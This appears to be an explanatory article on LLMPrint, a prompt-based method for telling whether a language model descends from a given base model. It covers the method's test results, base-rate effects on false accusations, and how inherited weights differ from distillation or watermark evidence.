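Random prompts are not especially good at distinguishing one base model from another. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* presents LLMPrint, which builds prompts for one particular base model. The owner picks pairs of tokens and, using the model's weights, searches for prompts that make it slightly prefer one token of each pair. If $g$ is the gap between the two logits, part of the search minimises

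$$\ln(1+e^{-g})+\alpha\,|g|$$

The first term rewards a preference for the chosen token, and the second keeps the preference small. For $\alpha=0.4$, the minimum is at $g=\ln1.5\approx0.41$, a 60–40 preference between the two tokens. Another term keeps all other tokens unlikely, so that they do not interfere after fine-tuning.

A fingerprint consists of about 300 such prompts. The owner counts how many of the base model's preferences the suspect shares and compares the result with the usual agreement among unrelated models. If unrelated models agree on 55% of the prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points, a threshold three standard deviations higher would be 67%. B3IT also uses near-ties, but it needs ties that break at the slightest change, whereas LLMPrint needs only enough of its preferences to survive.

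The tests covered five base models and 693 variants. The true positive rate is the share of real descendants that the method recognises. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from a test with access to token probabilities, and the second from a test that used only sampled tokens.

| Base model | True positives, post-trained | True positives, quantised | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
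| Llama 3 8B | 95.6% / 94.4% | 87.5% / 83.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% / 89.3% | 90.6% / 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.8% / 93.8% | 95.7% / 81.2% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 95.1% / 96.1% | 95.2% / 88.9% | 0.6% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 96.7% / 86.7% | 90.0% / 90.0% | 0.5% |

For comparison, LLMmap recognised 78.9% of the post-trained Llama descendants, with a false positive rate of 8.2%. In the test on quantised models, it recognised 33.3% of them and wrongly accepted 56.3% of unrelated models. LLMmap was designed to identify known models, so this was not quite its intended task.

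LLMPrint's false positive rates are very low, but they are less certain than they look given how many variants were tested. The unrelated models for each test were variants of the other four base models. Variants of one base tend to behave alike, so hundreds of correct rejections may provide little more evidence than four independent ones. Testing a wider range of base models would give a better estimate.

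Building a fingerprint for Llama 3 8B took about 60 GPU-hours. Checking a suspect model took 14 seconds with token probabilities and 28 minutes with sampled tokens, because the sampled version needs 100 answers to each of the 300 prompts. Building the fingerprint requires the base model's weights, so the owner of a closed model can do it but an outside investigator cannot. Developers can evade some fingerprints, so the lack of a match does not prove that a model is independent.

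### When few models are true descendants

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations. If a share $\pi$ of the models examined are true descendants, the share of flagged models that really are descendants is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take LLMPrint's results for post-trained versions of Qwen3 8B with sampled tokens, 93.8% and 1.5%. Among 1,000 models with ten true descendants, the method would flag about nine of the ten and about 15 unrelated models. The table compares this with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

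| True descendants among the models examined | Flagged models that are descendants, FPR 1.5% | Flagged models that are descendants, FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 87% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 48% |

The same match is therefore much stronger evidence against a model already suspected for other reasons than against one found by searching a whole model library. The precision figures from Nikolić and colleagues also depend on the share of derived models. In their collection of smaller models, 383 of 531 were derived from others, so precision would be lower in a collection with few descendants. They did not report false positive rates, which would have let readers recalculate precision for such a collection.

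*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fingerprints and watermarks, recommends reporting the true positive rate at a fixed maximum false positive rate. For a screening tool, that maximum has to be far below 1%. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.1% from zero takes thousands of unrelated models, and none of these tests had that many.

### Imitation or inherited weights?

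Provenance tests such as LLMPrint do not directly address the 2026 disputes between US and Chinese developers over distillation, which require different evidence. These tests are designed to detect descendants that began with the base model's weights, but a distilled model learns from another model's answers, often a competitor's, and inherits none of its weights.

A model can have one parent by weights and another by imitation. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model in the table above started from the weights of a Qwen model and then learned from answers written by DeepSeek-R1. A test for inherited weights should identify Qwen as the parent, while a test for imitation should identify DeepSeek-R1. A general similarity score could be higher for either, depending on the prompts.

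The best evidence that one model inherited another's weights is still a direct comparison of the weights. An accuser with a closed model can make this comparison privately if the accused developer has published its model's weights. If neither side will share its weights, the next best evidence is a close match on a fingerprint such as LLMPrint. But the unrelated models in the LLMPrint tests were selected for having a different base, not for having learned from the base model's answers, so the tests don't show how often a distilled model would match through imitation alone.

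To show that one model was trained to imitate another, an investigator has to rule out shared training data as the reason they behave alike, such as a public dataset or web pages that contain answers from the same chatbot. A fair comparison would include control models trained on the same public data but not on answers taken directly from the accuser's model. Outsiders rarely know enough about the training data to find such models.

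If the accuser's logs show millions of systematic queries from linked accounts, that would be evidence that someone collected answers on a large scale, but not that the answers were used to train a particular model. Similar behaviour in a model released soon afterwards would strengthen the case, especially if the similarity was greatest on the subjects of those queries.

A watermark could provide a more direct link. It is a signal that the developer adds on purpose, for example by slightly favouring certain tokens according to a secret key, whereas a fingerprint uses traits that a model already has. Liu and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which models trained on watermarked text learned to reproduce the watermark. Finding the watermark in a competitor's model would be good evidence that the competitor trained on the watermarked answers, but not that it had the weights. The watermark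 would have to be in place before anyone collected the answers, and it could still reach the competitor through a public dataset that someone else compiled.
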